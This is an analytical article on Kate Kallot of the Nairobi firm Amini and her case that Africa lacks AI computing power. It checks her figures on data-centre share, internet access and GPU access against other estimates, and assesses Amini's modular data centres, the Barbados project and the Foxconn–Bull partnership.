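# Kate Kallot on Computing Power and the Infrastructure Gap in African AI

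## Who Kate Kallot is and how compute became central to her argument

Kate Kallot is the founder and chief executive of Amini, a company in Nairobi that sells data systems and AI infrastructure to governments and firms in Africa, the Caribbean and other developing regions. She grew up in Paris in a family from the Central African Republic, and worked for the chip companies Intel, Arm and NVIDIA before she moved to Kenya. TIME magazine put her on its 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI.

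Since 2025 Kallot has argued that African countries, and poorer countries generally, have too little computing power to build their own AI. She thinks this keeps them using other people's systems, and that they should own small, local data centres to fix it. She came to this position gradually. In Amini's first two years she spoke mostly about a shortage of data and rarely mentioned computing power.

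### What compute is, and why building AI takes so much of it

Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models, and also the hardware that supplies it. Most of that hardware is GPUs (graphics processing units), chips originally designed to draw images on screens. They suit AI because they can do thousands of simple calculations at once, and running a model consists mostly of such calculations. Data centres are buildings that house GPUs and supply them with electricity, cooling and network connections. Anyone without a data centre can rent time on someone else's machines over the internet, an arrangement the industry calls the cloud.

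The usual measure of a data centre is the electrical power it can supply to its computers, in megawatts. At a Cape Town conference in November 2026, Boyd Chislett, an executive at the African operator Cassava Technologies, said that 40,000 GPUs need over 100 megawatts (Tredger, 2026, *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions*). This rough figure implies at least 2.5 kilowatts a chip, which presumably includes cooling and other equipment. Megawatts are a blunt measure of AI capacity, though, because a data centre that stores bank records can have the same capacity in megawatts as one full of GPUs.

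An AI model is a long list of numbers called parameters, and training sets their values. To train a language model, a computer takes a piece of text, has the model predict the next word, compares the prediction with the real word, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Inference is running the finished model to get answers, with the parameters fixed.

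As a rule of thumb, inference takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word). Training takes about six, because the computer must also work out the corrections to the parameters. A model with N parameters and a training text of D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations to train and 2 × N operations per token to run. Whatever the model's size, training it takes about as much computation as running it on a text three times as long as its training text.

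In November, Amini released Soma-1X Lite, a small document-reading model with two billion parameters that runs on a single GPU (Amini, 2026). If a model of that size were trained on a trillion tokens (a round number, for illustration), training would take as much computation as using the model to read three billion pages of a thousand tokens each. The largest models have far more parameters and train on more text, and the computation required grows with the product of the two.

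Training is also harder than inference to spread across locations. The GPUs training a model have to exchange results continually, so they usually sit together, connected by fast links, for weeks or months. Inference requests are separate, so different machines can answer them. TechCabal's *AI is now a geopolitical asset* (2026) describes how this affected African startups, which a decade ago could compete globally with rented cloud services and modest computing resources. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, instead need thousands of GPUs, sophisticated cooling and uninterrupted electricity.

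A single use of a model takes less compute than training it, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can consume more compute in total on inference than on training. Developers can also build with less compute by fine-tuning, which means taking an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) and continuing its training on local material. When Kallot talks about Africans building AI, she mostly means small models for particular purposes or adaptations of existing models, and her plan does not include a Kenyan rival to the biggest American systems.

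### From small devices to Amini

At Intel and Arm, Kallot worked on running trained AI models on users' own hardware without relying on the cloud, often in places with a poor internet connection or none. At Intel she led the development of the Neural Compute Stick, which ACM ByteCast's *Kate Kallot* (2025), the notes to a podcast interview, describes as the first AI development kit on a USB stick. A developer could plug it into an ordinary computer and run image recognition locally. At Arm, a British chip designer, she became a leading figure in tiny machine learning, or TinyML, which runs very small models on cheap, low-power chips like those in sensors and appliances.

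Kallot then became head of emerging areas at NVIDIA, the dominant maker of GPUs for AI. According to her profile on the company's blog, she oversaw developer relations for emerging markets. Developer relations means persuading programmers to use a company's products and helping them build with those products. The job put her in contact with developers in countries that the industry mostly ignored.

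She left NVIDIA in 2022 (Ma, 2025, *AI and tech are potentially the biggest equalizers Africa has ever seen*). The cryptocurrency news site BitKE also lists her as a co-founder and former chief impact officer of Mara, a pan-African cryptocurrency company, a role that short accounts of her career usually skip, going directly from NVIDIA to Amini. Amini dates from late 2022. In a 2024 interview with the bank UBS, she traced it to COP27, the United Nations climate conference in November 2022, where she was due to speak about AI and natural capital (forests, soils and other natural assets) and felt that talking was not enough.

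Amini, the company she started there, worked in environmental data. It combined satellite images with measurements on the ground so that insurers could price crop cover and food companies could monitor the farms that supplied them. Farmers received advice by text message. The announcement of Amini's first funding round described the company's "explicit purpose" as addressing Africa's data scarcity.

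That round raised $2 million. Salesforce Ventures led a second round, which added $4 million in December 2023 (Disrupt Africa, 2023). The total was still $6 million in June 2025, when Barfield profiled the company for the news agency AFP in *Nairobi startup’s bid to be ‘operating system for global South’* and reported that it had a staff of 25.

Amini now sells what Kallot recommends. Its entry for MIT Solve, a programme that backs social enterprises, lists small modular data centres among its products. In May 2026 the company announced a partnership with the manufacturer Foxconn and the French computer firm Bull to supply such equipment across Africa, which a firm with 25 people and $6 million could hardly do alone. Kallot therefore has a commercial interest when she tells a government that it should own a small data centre. This doesn't make her wrong, but it is a good reason to look for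 evidence from other people on the size of the problem and the cost of the remedy.

### From missing data to missing compute

"Data is the start of any economic revolution," Kallot told TIME in 2023, adding that a lack of it was one reason Africa had developed more slowly than the Global North. In her slides from the same year, Kallot (2023), *Climate Smart Supply Chains Using Data and AI*, she promised "super-powered infrastructure", by which she meant a system for collecting and checking environmental data. She has kept using the word "infrastructure" since then, but what she means by it has changed.

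At the TIME100 Africa Summit in Kigali in November 2023, Kallot made a different complaint. The moderator, Eugene Anangwe, asked what the missing link had been in getting tools, resources and mentorship to African technologists. In the recording on Dailymotion, Kallot answers that it was "big technology actually caring for African developers". She said the talent was already there and needed tools and a platform to show its work. She also criticised African investors, who in her experience understood financial technology and online shopping but not AI, and African legislators, who were copying rules from the United States and Europe. She mentioned compute only once, in passing, as the sort of thing American research labs come up with. Asked at the end about the next ten years, she hoped for companies building "core technology infrastructure from the ground in Africa", an early form of her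 later argument, though she did not yet present the lack of infrastructure as the main obstacle.

Compute was still absent from the 2024 UBS interview, which described the problem as a "vast data gap". Kallot (2025) raised it in a February 2025 commentary for Project Syndicate, which supplies opinion articles to newspapers. In the version that Gavi republished as *The Global South Needs to Own Its AI Revolution*, she asks for investment in distributed computing, meaning many smaller sites instead of one very large one. Some countries would host data centres and others smaller processing nodes, and governments would favour "local, rather than global, computational power". Compute is one of several remedies in the commentary, and she discusses it after coding in schools, local models and support for startups.

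For some months afterwards, Kallot made both arguments. *AI Data Infrastructure for the Global South with Kate Kallott* (Hanselman, 2025) presented an interview with her that April as a conversation about data gaps, and the ACM ByteCast notes did the same in May. In June she told AFP that emerging economies should build data centres together, but she still named a lack of data as the obstacle. "We're still in a very data-scarce environment," she said, and these countries could not adopt the newest systems until that changed.

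In July 2025, Kallot gave a keynote at AI for Good, a United Nations conference in Geneva. She said that whole regions risked being left out of the future, and that this was happening "by design". According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI in Africa* (2025), she described the divide in internet access and, directly after it, a compute divide, the unequal distribution of compute between countries. "Compute is not just about having GPUs in your backyard," she told the audience. She said the point was for a country's young people to use them to produce "localized intelligence".

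By May 2026 Kallot was using compute to explain her own career. Speaking in Nairobi at the Africa Forward Summit, in front of the presidents of Kenya and France, she raised the question of why she had left NVIDIA at the height of the AI boom. "The answer is in the statistics," she said, according to the captions of FindTube's video *Africa's future is here!*, and she cited Africa's tiny share of the world's compute. She was now also explicit about ownership, saying Amini would deploy equipment "so that finally, we can own and operate our own infrastructure".

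This is hard to reconcile with what she and her company said nearer the time, when they cited a climate conference and a shortage of environmental data. She may have had more than one reason for leaving, and after working at NVIDIA she certainly knew who had GPUs and who didn't. But the earlier statements are better evidence of what she thought in 2022, and they suggest that the compute argument dates from about 2025.

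Kallot's emphasis probably shifted from data to compute partly because African AI policy changed. According to TechCabal, policy a few years ago was about ethics, digital literacy and help for startups, but by 2026 governments were discussing cloud infrastructure and regional computing capacity. Kallot was advising and selling to some of those governments. Her products changed too, and each time she said Africa lacked what she was selling, which was data in 2023 and compute in 2026. This could be marketing, but it fits sincere belief equally well, because a founder who became convinced that compute was the bottleneck would start selling it. She also kept her earlier argument about data, and Soma exists to turn paper records into data.

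### A steady preference for the small and applied

Kallot's view of what counts as innovation is the most stable part of her position. In Kigali she described a developer who had built a smart camera that could identify animals in the bush offline. "That is innovation for us," she said, whatever the rest of the world thought. The camera is the kind of TinyML project she had promoted at Arm, and Amini's head of data science also came from the TinyML community.

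She has repeated this preference in nearly every setting since. In the February 2025 commentary, she advised poorer countries to draw on their young populations "rather than chasing the largest models or building supercomputers", and she said almost the same in the Geneva keynote. Speaking to AFP, she recommended "more applied AI innovation rather than fundamental research". *How Africa can re-imagine its artificial intelligence future* (Del Monaco, Thigo and Massally, 2026) quotes her warning against a "billion-dollar hyperscale trap". Hyperscale data centres are the very large ones that the biggest cloud companies build. When Amini released Soma in November 2026, she said the company had asked "how small we could build". She already had this preference at Intel and Arm, before Amini had anything to sell, so her commercial interest explains it less well than it explains her emphasis on compute.

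However, she doesn't like others telling developers to keep their AI systems small. In the commentary, she argues that the "green AI" and "frugal AI" movements imply that developers in poorer countries can't make sustainable choices for themselves.

Kallot's complaint about missing compute is in some tension with her view that constraints can be a strength. She called the absence of older infrastructure "our biggest strength" in the commentary, and she has described constraint as a superpower both in Geneva and in the Soma announcement. If scarcity makes developers inventive, it is odd to treat it as the thing that holds them back. The two claims are most consistent if she is asking for a modest amount of compute under local control, far less than the United States or China has. Her remark in Geneva that not every country has to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of infrastructure supports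 that reading.

But on that reading, Africa's share of the world's data centres is a poor measure of how much compute it lacks. Amini says Soma processes about 15,000 pages an hour, so one installation running all year would process about 130 million. A ministry that wants to digitise its land registry needs that installation and a reliable power supply, regardless of how many GPUs the United States has.

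## The gap she describes and what the figures show

In her Geneva keynote of July 2025, Kallot gave figures for the divides in internet access and computing power. The United States and China have 90% of the world's data centre capacity and 21.6% of its people, she said, and most of the remaining capacity is in Europe. Africa has 19% of the world's people and less than 1% of the capacity. Worldwide, 2.6 billion people have no internet connection. "Unconnected for me truly means invisible," she says in Digital Watch's transcript, because companies train AI models on data from the internet and people who are offline contribute none of it.

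Her figure for Africa is sound. The 90% figure is too high for data centres but about right for AI compute. The number of people offline has fallen since she spoke.

### The American and Chinese share

Nobody has a full count of the world's data centres. *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*, a World Bank study (Qiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), points out that companies guard the details as trade secrets. Every published share is therefore an estimate that depends heavily on what the researchers chose to count.

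The consultancy Rystad Energy estimated installed capacity, according to Axios (2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated how much electricity data centres use, and *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its figures by region. Qiang and colleagues used co-location capacity, the space that data centre owners rent to other companies, which leaves out data centres that a company runs for itself. The research group Epoch AI measured only the combined performance of large GPU clusters.

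| Measure | United States | China | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed data centre capacity, 2025 | 42% | 21% | 63% |
| Electricity used by data centres, 2024 | 44% | 25% | 69% |
| Co-location capacity, June 2025 | nearly 40% | 7% | about 47% |
| Performance of GPU clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 90% |

Only the GPU measure reaches Kallot's 90%. Some estimates of the American share of data centres are higher than Rystad's. Most of these are roughly half, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). Even with Rystad's figure for China added, the two countries' combined share is only about 70%.

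*Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, from the South African Institute of International Affairs, gives a figure closer to Kallot's. It puts the share of data centre capacity hosted by the United States and China at "roughly 86%", but gives no source. The IEA's electricity figures add up to 85% for the United States, China and Europe together, so the 86% may originally have included Europe. That is a guess, but 86% is well above every estimate for the two countries that has a known method.

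Kallot may have applied a figure for AI compute to data centres in general. She may also have used a figure for who operates the machines rather than where they are. Researchers at Oxford checked the websites of nine cloud providers and found 132 cloud regions (clusters of large, linked data centres) with AI chips. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that American companies run 87 of them and Chinese companies 39, which makes 95% between them. But only 36% of the regions are located in those two countries. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union.

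A month after the keynote, Shikwambane (2025) wrote in *Locked Out by Design*, a post for the South African company Lelapa AI, that the two countries "operate over 90%" of usable infrastructure. The 95% figure is also limited because the Oxford team picked three American, three Chinese and three European providers, so a small African cloud company could not have appeared in the results. The team also counted each cloud region as one, whatever its size.

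None of these shares measures access, since a developer in Nairobi can rent a GPU in Virginia. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which gives the same 75% and 15% as Epoch AI, warns that a machine's location does not establish who owns it or who can use it.

### Africa's less than 1%

Obinna Isiadinso, who leads data centre investment at the World Bank's private-sector arm, puts Africa's installed capacity at about 500 megawatts and calls this 1% of the world's. But *Africa’s digital capacity lags as 1.4b people shares 1% compute power*, in The Guardian (Nigeria), gives a world total of 122 gigawatts from the newspaper's own check, which makes Africa's share 0.4%. Electricity use gives a similar share. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* reports that African data centres used less than one kilowatt-hour per person in 2024, against about 540 in the United States. At that rate, Africa's roughly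 1.5 billion people would account for less than 0.4% of the 415 terawatt-hours used by data centres worldwide.

So Kallot's "less than 1%" is well supported, and the true figure may be well below that. Most African countries are below even the continental average. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) counts 64 data centres in South Africa, 14 in Morocco and 13 in Egypt, and the IEA expects South Africa's data centre electricity use per head in 2030 to be more than 15 times the African average.

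In Nairobi in May 2026, Kallot changed what the number referred to, saying that Africa had "less than 1% of the global compute capacity", according to FindTube's captions. This sounds like a claim about AI hardware, and the evidence for it is weaker. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) puts Africa and Latin America's combined share of AI compute at 3%, so Africa's share could be well above 1% or close to zero.

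The indirect evidence supports her. Qiang and colleagues found that Sub-Saharan Africa's share of the 500 most powerful supercomputers rounds to zero, and the Oxford census found AI chips in public clouds in only one African country, South Africa. In *Africa's AI moment*, a World Economic Forum article, Tsado and Miller say that Africa has "far less" of the world's GPU infrastructure than of its data centres, but they give no figure.

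Kallot always compares these shares with population, but they look different when compared with income. In the World Bank study, sub-Saharan Africa has 16% of the world's people, 2% of its economic output and 1% of its co-location capacity. Low- and middle-income countries other than China have 65% of the people, 19% of the output and 16% of the capacity. Ordinary data centres are therefore distributed roughly in line with economic output, but supercomputers are much more concentrated, and the same group of countries has only 1% of their total performance. This makes the 2026 version of her statistic more informative, even though fewer people have measured it.

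New construction will probably widen the gap in absolute terms. Brookings reports that 23 gigawatts of data centre capacity were under construction in September 2025, about 75% of it in the United States. The US share, about 17 gigawatts, is more than thirty times the capacity Isiadinso says Africa has installed.

### Who is offline

The figure of 2.6 billion people offline came from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, and was the latest available when Kallot spoke. In the same speech, she said that "close to half" of the world's population lacked internet access, but 2.6 billion was about 32%.

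The ITU later lowered its estimate for 2024 to 2.3 billion, or 29%, in *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025). By November 2026, the number was down to 2 billion, or 24%, according to ITU (2026).

For Africa alone, "half" would understate the share of people offline. The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *Only 36% of Africa connected despite six billion global online population* reports the ITU's 2025 figure of 36% online, which leaves roughly 950 million people offline. This agrees with Kallot's statement in Riyadh that October, reported by Fortune (2025), that nearly a billion Africans were still offline.

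The ITU estimates that about 97% of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G mobile network, so most people who are offline could get a signal. Lack of coverage is only a small part of the problem, and price is a larger one. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income, about three times the usual affordability target of 2%.

Getting people online would also not make them visible to AI models in Kallot's sense. Someone who uses a small data plan for voice messages adds little to the text used to train models, and Qiang and colleagues report that more than half of open-source training datasets are in English. Her point about representation is therefore partly about language, and it would hold even if everyone had a connection.

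### What a developer can actually use

GPUs cost about the same everywhere, so they are hardest to afford where incomes are low. According to *Bridging the new digital divide*, a report by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, the price of a GPU is 75% of annual GDP per head in Kenya and 69% in Senegal. Kenya's GDP per head is a little over $2,000, so that GPU must cost about $1,500, roughly the price of a good gaming card. NVIDIA's most powerful chips sell for as much as $40,000, or nearly twenty years of Kenyan GDP per head. In Ethiopia, high import taxes add to the price, and limits on foreign currency make it hard to pay cloud companies abroad.

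Renting removes the purchase price but brings other difficulties. Only a handful of undersea cables connect Africa to the servers in Europe and North America that process much of its data, which adds delay and makes outages more likely. The delay matters for live speech recognition but hardly at all for an overnight training run. Cost can matter more than distance. The Decoder reports that Amini and another Kenyan startup, Qhala, worked at night because overseas capacity was cheaper then. Kallot has had this problem herself, though she now also has a commercial interest in it.

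Tsado and Lee (2024) tried to measure access directly in *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power it needs*. Alexander Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, which promotes GPU clusters in Africa, and Celina Lee founded Zindi, a network of African data scientists. They looked at how 11,000 Zindi members got their compute. About 1% had GPUs in their offices and could use them freely, paying only for electricity. Another 4% paid for cloud GPUs, usually with donated credits or investors' money. The remaining 95% used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, a free service that runs code on Google's machines and limits each person's GPU time.

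This is useful evidence of how people work, but it doesn't support the title. Tsado and Lee measured what members used but didn't establish what they needed. A student learning to classify images may need nothing beyond Colab, and a network that anyone can join will have many students. But some of the 5% had less than they wanted. The study also has no comparison group, and a sample of American hobbyists might include many who use free notebooks too.

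Their prices also need checking. They write that most of those who paid for cloud GPUs could afford about $1,000 a month, enough for roughly two hours a day on an A100, an NVIDIA chip from 2020. That is about sixty hours a month, at about $17 an hour. Later in the same post, a startup spends $5,000 a month for five hours a day on the same chip, or about $33 an hour.

In 2024 Amazon's list price for a server with eight A100s was about $33 an hour, or roughly $4 a chip, and some smaller providers charged less. Tsado and Lee probably used the price of the whole server in their second example. The $17 figure is harder to explain, unless it covers several chips or extras such as storage. At $4 an hour, $1,000 buys about eight hours a day on one chip for a month. That is four times what they said, but still a tight limit for a company training models.

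Tsado and Miller later repeated the 5% figure as the share of "AI innovators" with reliable access to advanced compute, but offered no new sample. The figure dates from 2024 or earlier and covers only one network's members. Operators have since started installing more GPUs in Africa.

### Whether the gap exists "by design"

Kallot's claim that regions are being left out "by design" is harder to test, because she didn't say whose design it was. Later in the keynote she spoke about her grandfather Joseph, a police chief who had returned to the Central African Republic to change it from within. The dictator Bokassa killed him in 1969. She then warned that AI could deepen the extraction her family's region had already suffered. Her family's story explains why she sees exclusion as something people do to others, but it isn't evidence about data centres.

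She could mean that somebody wants Africa to have little compute, or that companies and governments made choices that suited themselves and had foreseeable effects on Africa. Shikwambane's version, "It's not an accident. It's a choice", could mean either.

Ordinary business reasons explain much of the pattern. Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled where companies put data centres and found that how quickly a site can get power matters most. A year's delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life, so a company should be willing to pay double American electricity prices to open a year sooner. If that is right, cheap renewable energy won't attract builders to a country where a grid connection takes years. Aykut and colleagues add that investors also look for fibre networks, access to finance, predictable regulation and large customers nearby.

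Low demand is a further problem. Tsado and Miller estimate that African researchers and smaller firms will lack 7 million GPU hours for training models over three years. A GPU running continuously provides about 26,000 hours in that time, so about 270 GPUs would cover the shortfall. They also report that many African data centre operators have under-used racks. High prices surely hide some demand, since people don't plan projects they can't afford, and the estimate leaves out inference. Even so, a company deciding where to put tens of thousands of GPUs could look elsewhere because of low demand, without any hostility to Africa.

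Other evidence fits the weaker meaning of "by design" fairly well. According to Tsado and Miller, lenders charge African infrastructure projects a premium although few of the projects default, which would mean that prejudice partly explains the high cost of capital. Tsado and Lee report that donated cloud credits rarely give African researchers access to the newer GPUs, and that the researchers typically have to wait until users in places like the United States have stopped work, an order of priority that somebody chose. Governments also ration chips on purpose. The Decoder cites American export restrictions and a deal in which the United Arab Emirates got access to NVIDIA and Microsoft products in exchange for excluding Chinese technology, but neither case shows an intention to keep chips from Africans.

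Evidence of intent in the stronger sense would include officials refusing export licences to African buyers without a security reason, or chip makers and cloud companies turning down African orders and sites that offered the same return as ones they accepted elsewhere. Without such evidence, a researcher could compare African countries with others of similar income, power supply and demand to see whether the African ones still have less compute. The World Bank's shares allow only a crude version of this comparison. Sub-Saharan Africa has about half the co-location capacity that its economic output would suggest, and unreliable power and expensive credit could account for a shortfall of that size. But the shares are rounded to whole percentages, so the true shortfall could be close to nothing or much more than half.

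## What she proposes to build, and whether it can work

Kallot proposes keeping AI small enough that a poor country can run it on its own. A ministry would use compact models fitted to its tasks, run in a domestic data centre that starts small and draws on renewable power. Neighbouring countries would share what none of them could afford alone, and local engineers would operate the equipment. By the numbers, her plan looks workable for small sites but less so for the largest ones Amini offers. There is little public evidence so far that Amini has a data centre in operation.

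### Small models, small sites and shared capacity

The parts of the plan support one another because a small model needs few GPUs, a few GPUs need little electricity, and a small site can go where the electricity already is. In Dailymotion's *Clean By Design*, a recording of a panel apparently from 2025, Siddharth Singh of the IEA said that builders can finish a hyperscale data centre in about 18 months, but that the transmission lines and transformers to supply it can take eight to ten years. Kallot argued for smaller data centres in places like Kenya, where she said renewables supply 90% of the grid's power.

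Sasha Luccioni, a climate researcher at the AI platform Hugging Face, made much the same case for Canada, and her support is useful because she doesn't sell data centres. She said five smaller data centres could use existing renewable power, while one large one would probably need a new gas plant.

Kallot wants countries to pool compute because many African countries lack the power or water for a data centre. "Some countries will build, some countries will buy, some countries will help power," she told the panel. Pooling is hard to reconcile with Amini's promise to customers that "your servers and data never leave your borders", because a country that buys time on its neighbour's machines has to send its data to that neighbour. It could keep tax and health records at home and send the rest abroad, but it would then be only partly sovereign in Amini's sense.

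Training people is likely to take longest. In her 2025 commentary, Kallot suggested compulsory coding classes and pointed to Vietnam, where children start them in third grade. Marie-Antoinette Rose Quatre of the African Peer Review Mechanism, which reviews how African states govern, said at the Cape Town conference in November 2026 that 57% of the continent's schools have no computers, Tredger reports. Amini says it has trained more than 15,000 people in 42 African countries.

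### How Amini's products fit together

Amini sells a stack of seven layers. Suppose a land ministry wants to answer citizens' questions from paper title deeds. The GPUs and storage sit in Pods, Amini's modular data centres, which range from 100 kilowatts to 25 megawatts. Ulap, a private 4G or 5G network, connects the ministry's offices to the Pods and keeps working if the commercial networks fail. Amini Cloud assigns each task to a machine based on the country's data rules, the sensitivity of the data and the cost.

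Soma, the document-reading system, turns the deeds into searchable text. Origin combines that text with records from other departments. Bridge lets AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) work across those records, with permissions and a log of their actions. The applications, such as a chat assistant for citizens, form the top layer.

All the performance figures come from Amini. The company reports that Soma is 99% accurate on typed text and 95% accurate on handwriting, but doesn't specify whether it counts characters or words. If it counts words, a 400-word handwritten page would contain about 20 errors. That would be tolerable for searching an archive, but dangerous if the records were used to settle who owns a field.

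Amini also says Soma is 250,000 times faster than manual work. If the small version processes 15,000 pages an hour, as Amini says, a clerk would have to take almost 17 hours a page for that to be true. The 250,000 figure may be for many machines running at once.

Ulap works by finding radio frequencies that their licence holders aren't using. Amini reports 94.2% accuracy at this and a delay of 23 milliseconds, which is short enough for a phone call. The accuracy figure is harder to judge, because some errors only waste a free frequency and others would interfere with someone's licensed signal.

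### Barbados

Barbados is the best documented of Amini's government projects. Kallot told her Geneva audience in July 2025 that Amini was equipping the government with "our first microdata center", according to Digital Watch's transcript. In January 2026 she said the company was "deploying" its whole stack there, from modular data centres to applications. But she also said that "Barbados will have its own computer resources" once the plan was complete (Brathwaite (2026), in *Govt deepens digital sovereignty drive with AI partnership*), and the technology minister, Jonathan Reid, referred to data centres "we're going to be building". The event launched a 12-week course for ten young technologists, who were to help digitise government data.

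In March, Mark Hill, who runs the state agency Export Barbados, told parliament about a data centre site at Greenland, in the north of the island. *Minister unveils $188m plan to build "world-class" digital economy by 2030* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the site would start with a 100-kilowatt system and later grow to 15 megawatts, of which the government would own five and private investors could build the other ten. Workers had started clearing the ground. *Barbados to establish first data centre in St. Andrew* (Caribbean Broadcasting Corporation, 2026) calls it the country's first data centre, so the one Kallot mentioned in Geneva was presumably not running yet.

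Neither report names Amini as the supplier, but it probably is, since 100 kilowatts is the size of its smallest Pod and Reid had said the partnership would extend to data centres.

The work visibly under way is on paper records. *Spotlight on Amini* (SDGCounting and Kickert, 2026) describes a centre in Barbados that digitises national archives going back to the 1660s, including a large collection on the slave trade. Floods and a fire have already destroyed some of the originals. The profile, published in November, mentions no installed compute. Starting with the records is sensible, because a government data centre is of little use until there is data to process. It also means that there is no evidence yet from Barbados on whether a small country can keep a Pod running.

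### The partnership with Foxconn and Bull

Under the May 2026 deal, Foxconn supplies the servers and modular units, Bull makes the parts work together, and Amini finds the customers and handles installation (tech.africa's *Amini, Foxconn and Bull form Africa sovereign AI partnership* (2026)). The partners say they can deploy a site in under 12 months, run it on variable power and expand it as demand grows. The manufacturing side is credible, since TechTrends KE's *New Alliance Between Amini, Foxconn, and Bull Aims to Reshape Sovereign AI* reports that Foxconn already builds AI servers for the hyperscale companies and that Bull had worked with Amini before.

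The commercial side is much less clear, because the partners announced no site, order or financing. In November, SDGCounting and Kickert still put Amini's disclosed funding at about $6 million. The GPUs alone for a 25-megawatt site could cost $400 million (about 10,000 chips at $40,000 each), so the customer or a lender would have to pay. Political support is clearer. French President Emmanuel Macron praised the deal, and People Daily reports that the summit's declaration called for investment in regional data centres and compute.

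Kallot announced the partnership in her summit talk, but FindTube's automatic captions wrongly give the partners as "Safaricom and Bill". The mistake is easy to miss because Safaricom, a Kenyan telecoms company, does have a data centre partnership with the Nairobi operator iXAfrica.

### Cassava, Microsoft and cloud credits

Cassava Technologies builds GPU sites and rents them out. It recently opened one with 2,000 GPUs in Cape Town, and Tsado and Miller report that it plans to deploy 12,000 with NVIDIA. It also has 116,000 kilometres of fibre across Africa. Because customers share the chips, one customer's job can start when another's ends, so the chips stand idle less often, and a startup can use them without buying any. Snehar Shah, iXAfrica's chief executive, argues similarly that centralised data centres are more efficient than server rooms that each firm owns (allAfrica's *Africa's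 AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026)), though he and Cassava also have a commercial interest.

In 2024, Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, announced a much bigger project, a $1 billion data centre next to geothermal power at Olkaria in Kenya. It would have given East Africa its own region of Microsoft's cloud. Construction had not started by August 2025, and President William Ruto later indicated that the plan would probably be dropped, because running the data centre would mean cutting off electricity to half of Kenya (TechCabal Insights' *Africa’s AI sovereignty problem is really an energy problem* (2026)).

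That claim can only refer to the full build, and even then it is an exaggeration. Sandy Okoth of the agency Invest Kenya said the project was to start with a 100-megawatt pilot and grow to one gigawatt. Kenya had about 3,000 megawatts of generating capacity and a peak demand of 2,400. The full build would have taken a third of that capacity, or 42% of peak demand. The pilot would have needed about 3% of capacity, and on paper Kenya had 600 megawatts to spare, six times what the pilot required.

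Okoth said the main obstacle was risk. G42 reportedly wanted government guarantees for the expansion, and he said these would have left taxpayers liable for a private investment. So the failure is weak evidence that Kenya can't power a large data centre, and better evidence that such projects can leave a government with risks it doesn't want.

Kallot had a different complaint about the large companies. She told the panel that Microsoft "has been building" in Kenya while citizens' data was still going to servers abroad. If the panel took place in early or mid-2025, as seems likely, there had been little or no construction by then.

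The cheapest alternative is to subsidise access, for instance with cloud credits, instead of building anything. Researchers can use GPUs immediately, and someone else maintains them. India subsidises compute this way, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #64 Local AI Policy Pathways for Sustainable Digital Economies*. Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025) covers a proposal by Fabio Steibel of the Brazilian institute ITS Rio for a "GAVI for AI", modelled on the alliance that gets vaccines to poorer countries. But credits run out, and donors decide who gets them and which machines they can be used on.

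### What a Pod can run and what it cannot train

Figures from Cassava's Boyd Chislett work out to about 2.5 kilowatts per GPU. Dividing a project's power by that number gives a rough count of its GPUs. Cassava's GPU numbers are public, so multiplying them by 2.5 kilowatts gives a rough estimate of its power.

| Project | Power | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest Amini Pod | 100 kW | 40 |
| Cassava, Cape Town | about 5 MW | 2,000 |
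| Barbados, government's part | 5 MW | 2,000 |
| Barbados, full plan | 15 MW | 6,000 |
| Largest Amini Pod site | 25 MW | 10,000 |
| Cassava's plan with NVIDIA | about 30 MW | 12,000 |
| Microsoft and G42, pilot | 100 MW | 40,000 |
| Microsoft and G42, full build | 1,000 MW | 400,000 |

Amini and Cassava therefore differ less in size than their descriptions suggest. The largest Pod site would have five times as many GPUs as Cassava's site in Cape Town. The main difference is that Amini wants the customer to own the machines.

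The forty GPUs in a 100-kilowatt Pod are plenty for the work Kallot describes. If each processed documents at the speed Amini gives for its small Soma model, the Pod could process about five billion pages a year, surely far more than Barbados has. The Pod could also run very large models. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, which fits in the memory of 13 NVIDIA H100s, 2022 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The Pod could hold two copies and still have memory left to process requests. That would be enough capacity for a civil service, but not for a popular public chatbot.

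It could train small models too. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. Training a two-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²² operations, so 40 chips would finish in about nine days.

Even a 25-megawatt site is too small to train the largest models in a practical amount of time. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which ten thousand H100s could do in two months. It estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, released in 2025, which would take the same chips four years. Newer chips would shorten this, but the leading companies are buying those too. According to DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*, Anthropic and the cloud company Nscale signed a $45 billion compute agreement in August 2026. That is more than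 a hundred times the cost of the GPUs in the 25-megawatt site.

Pooling wouldn't close this gap. Ten countries with a Pod each could run inference for one another when a site failed or was full, but they couldn't easily train one large model together over slow international links. Luccioni recommends distributing training, and some methods need less communication, but they don't make ten small sites equivalent to one large one. This limits Kallot's plan but doesn't defeat it, because she isn't trying to build the largest models.

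### Power, cost and idle machines

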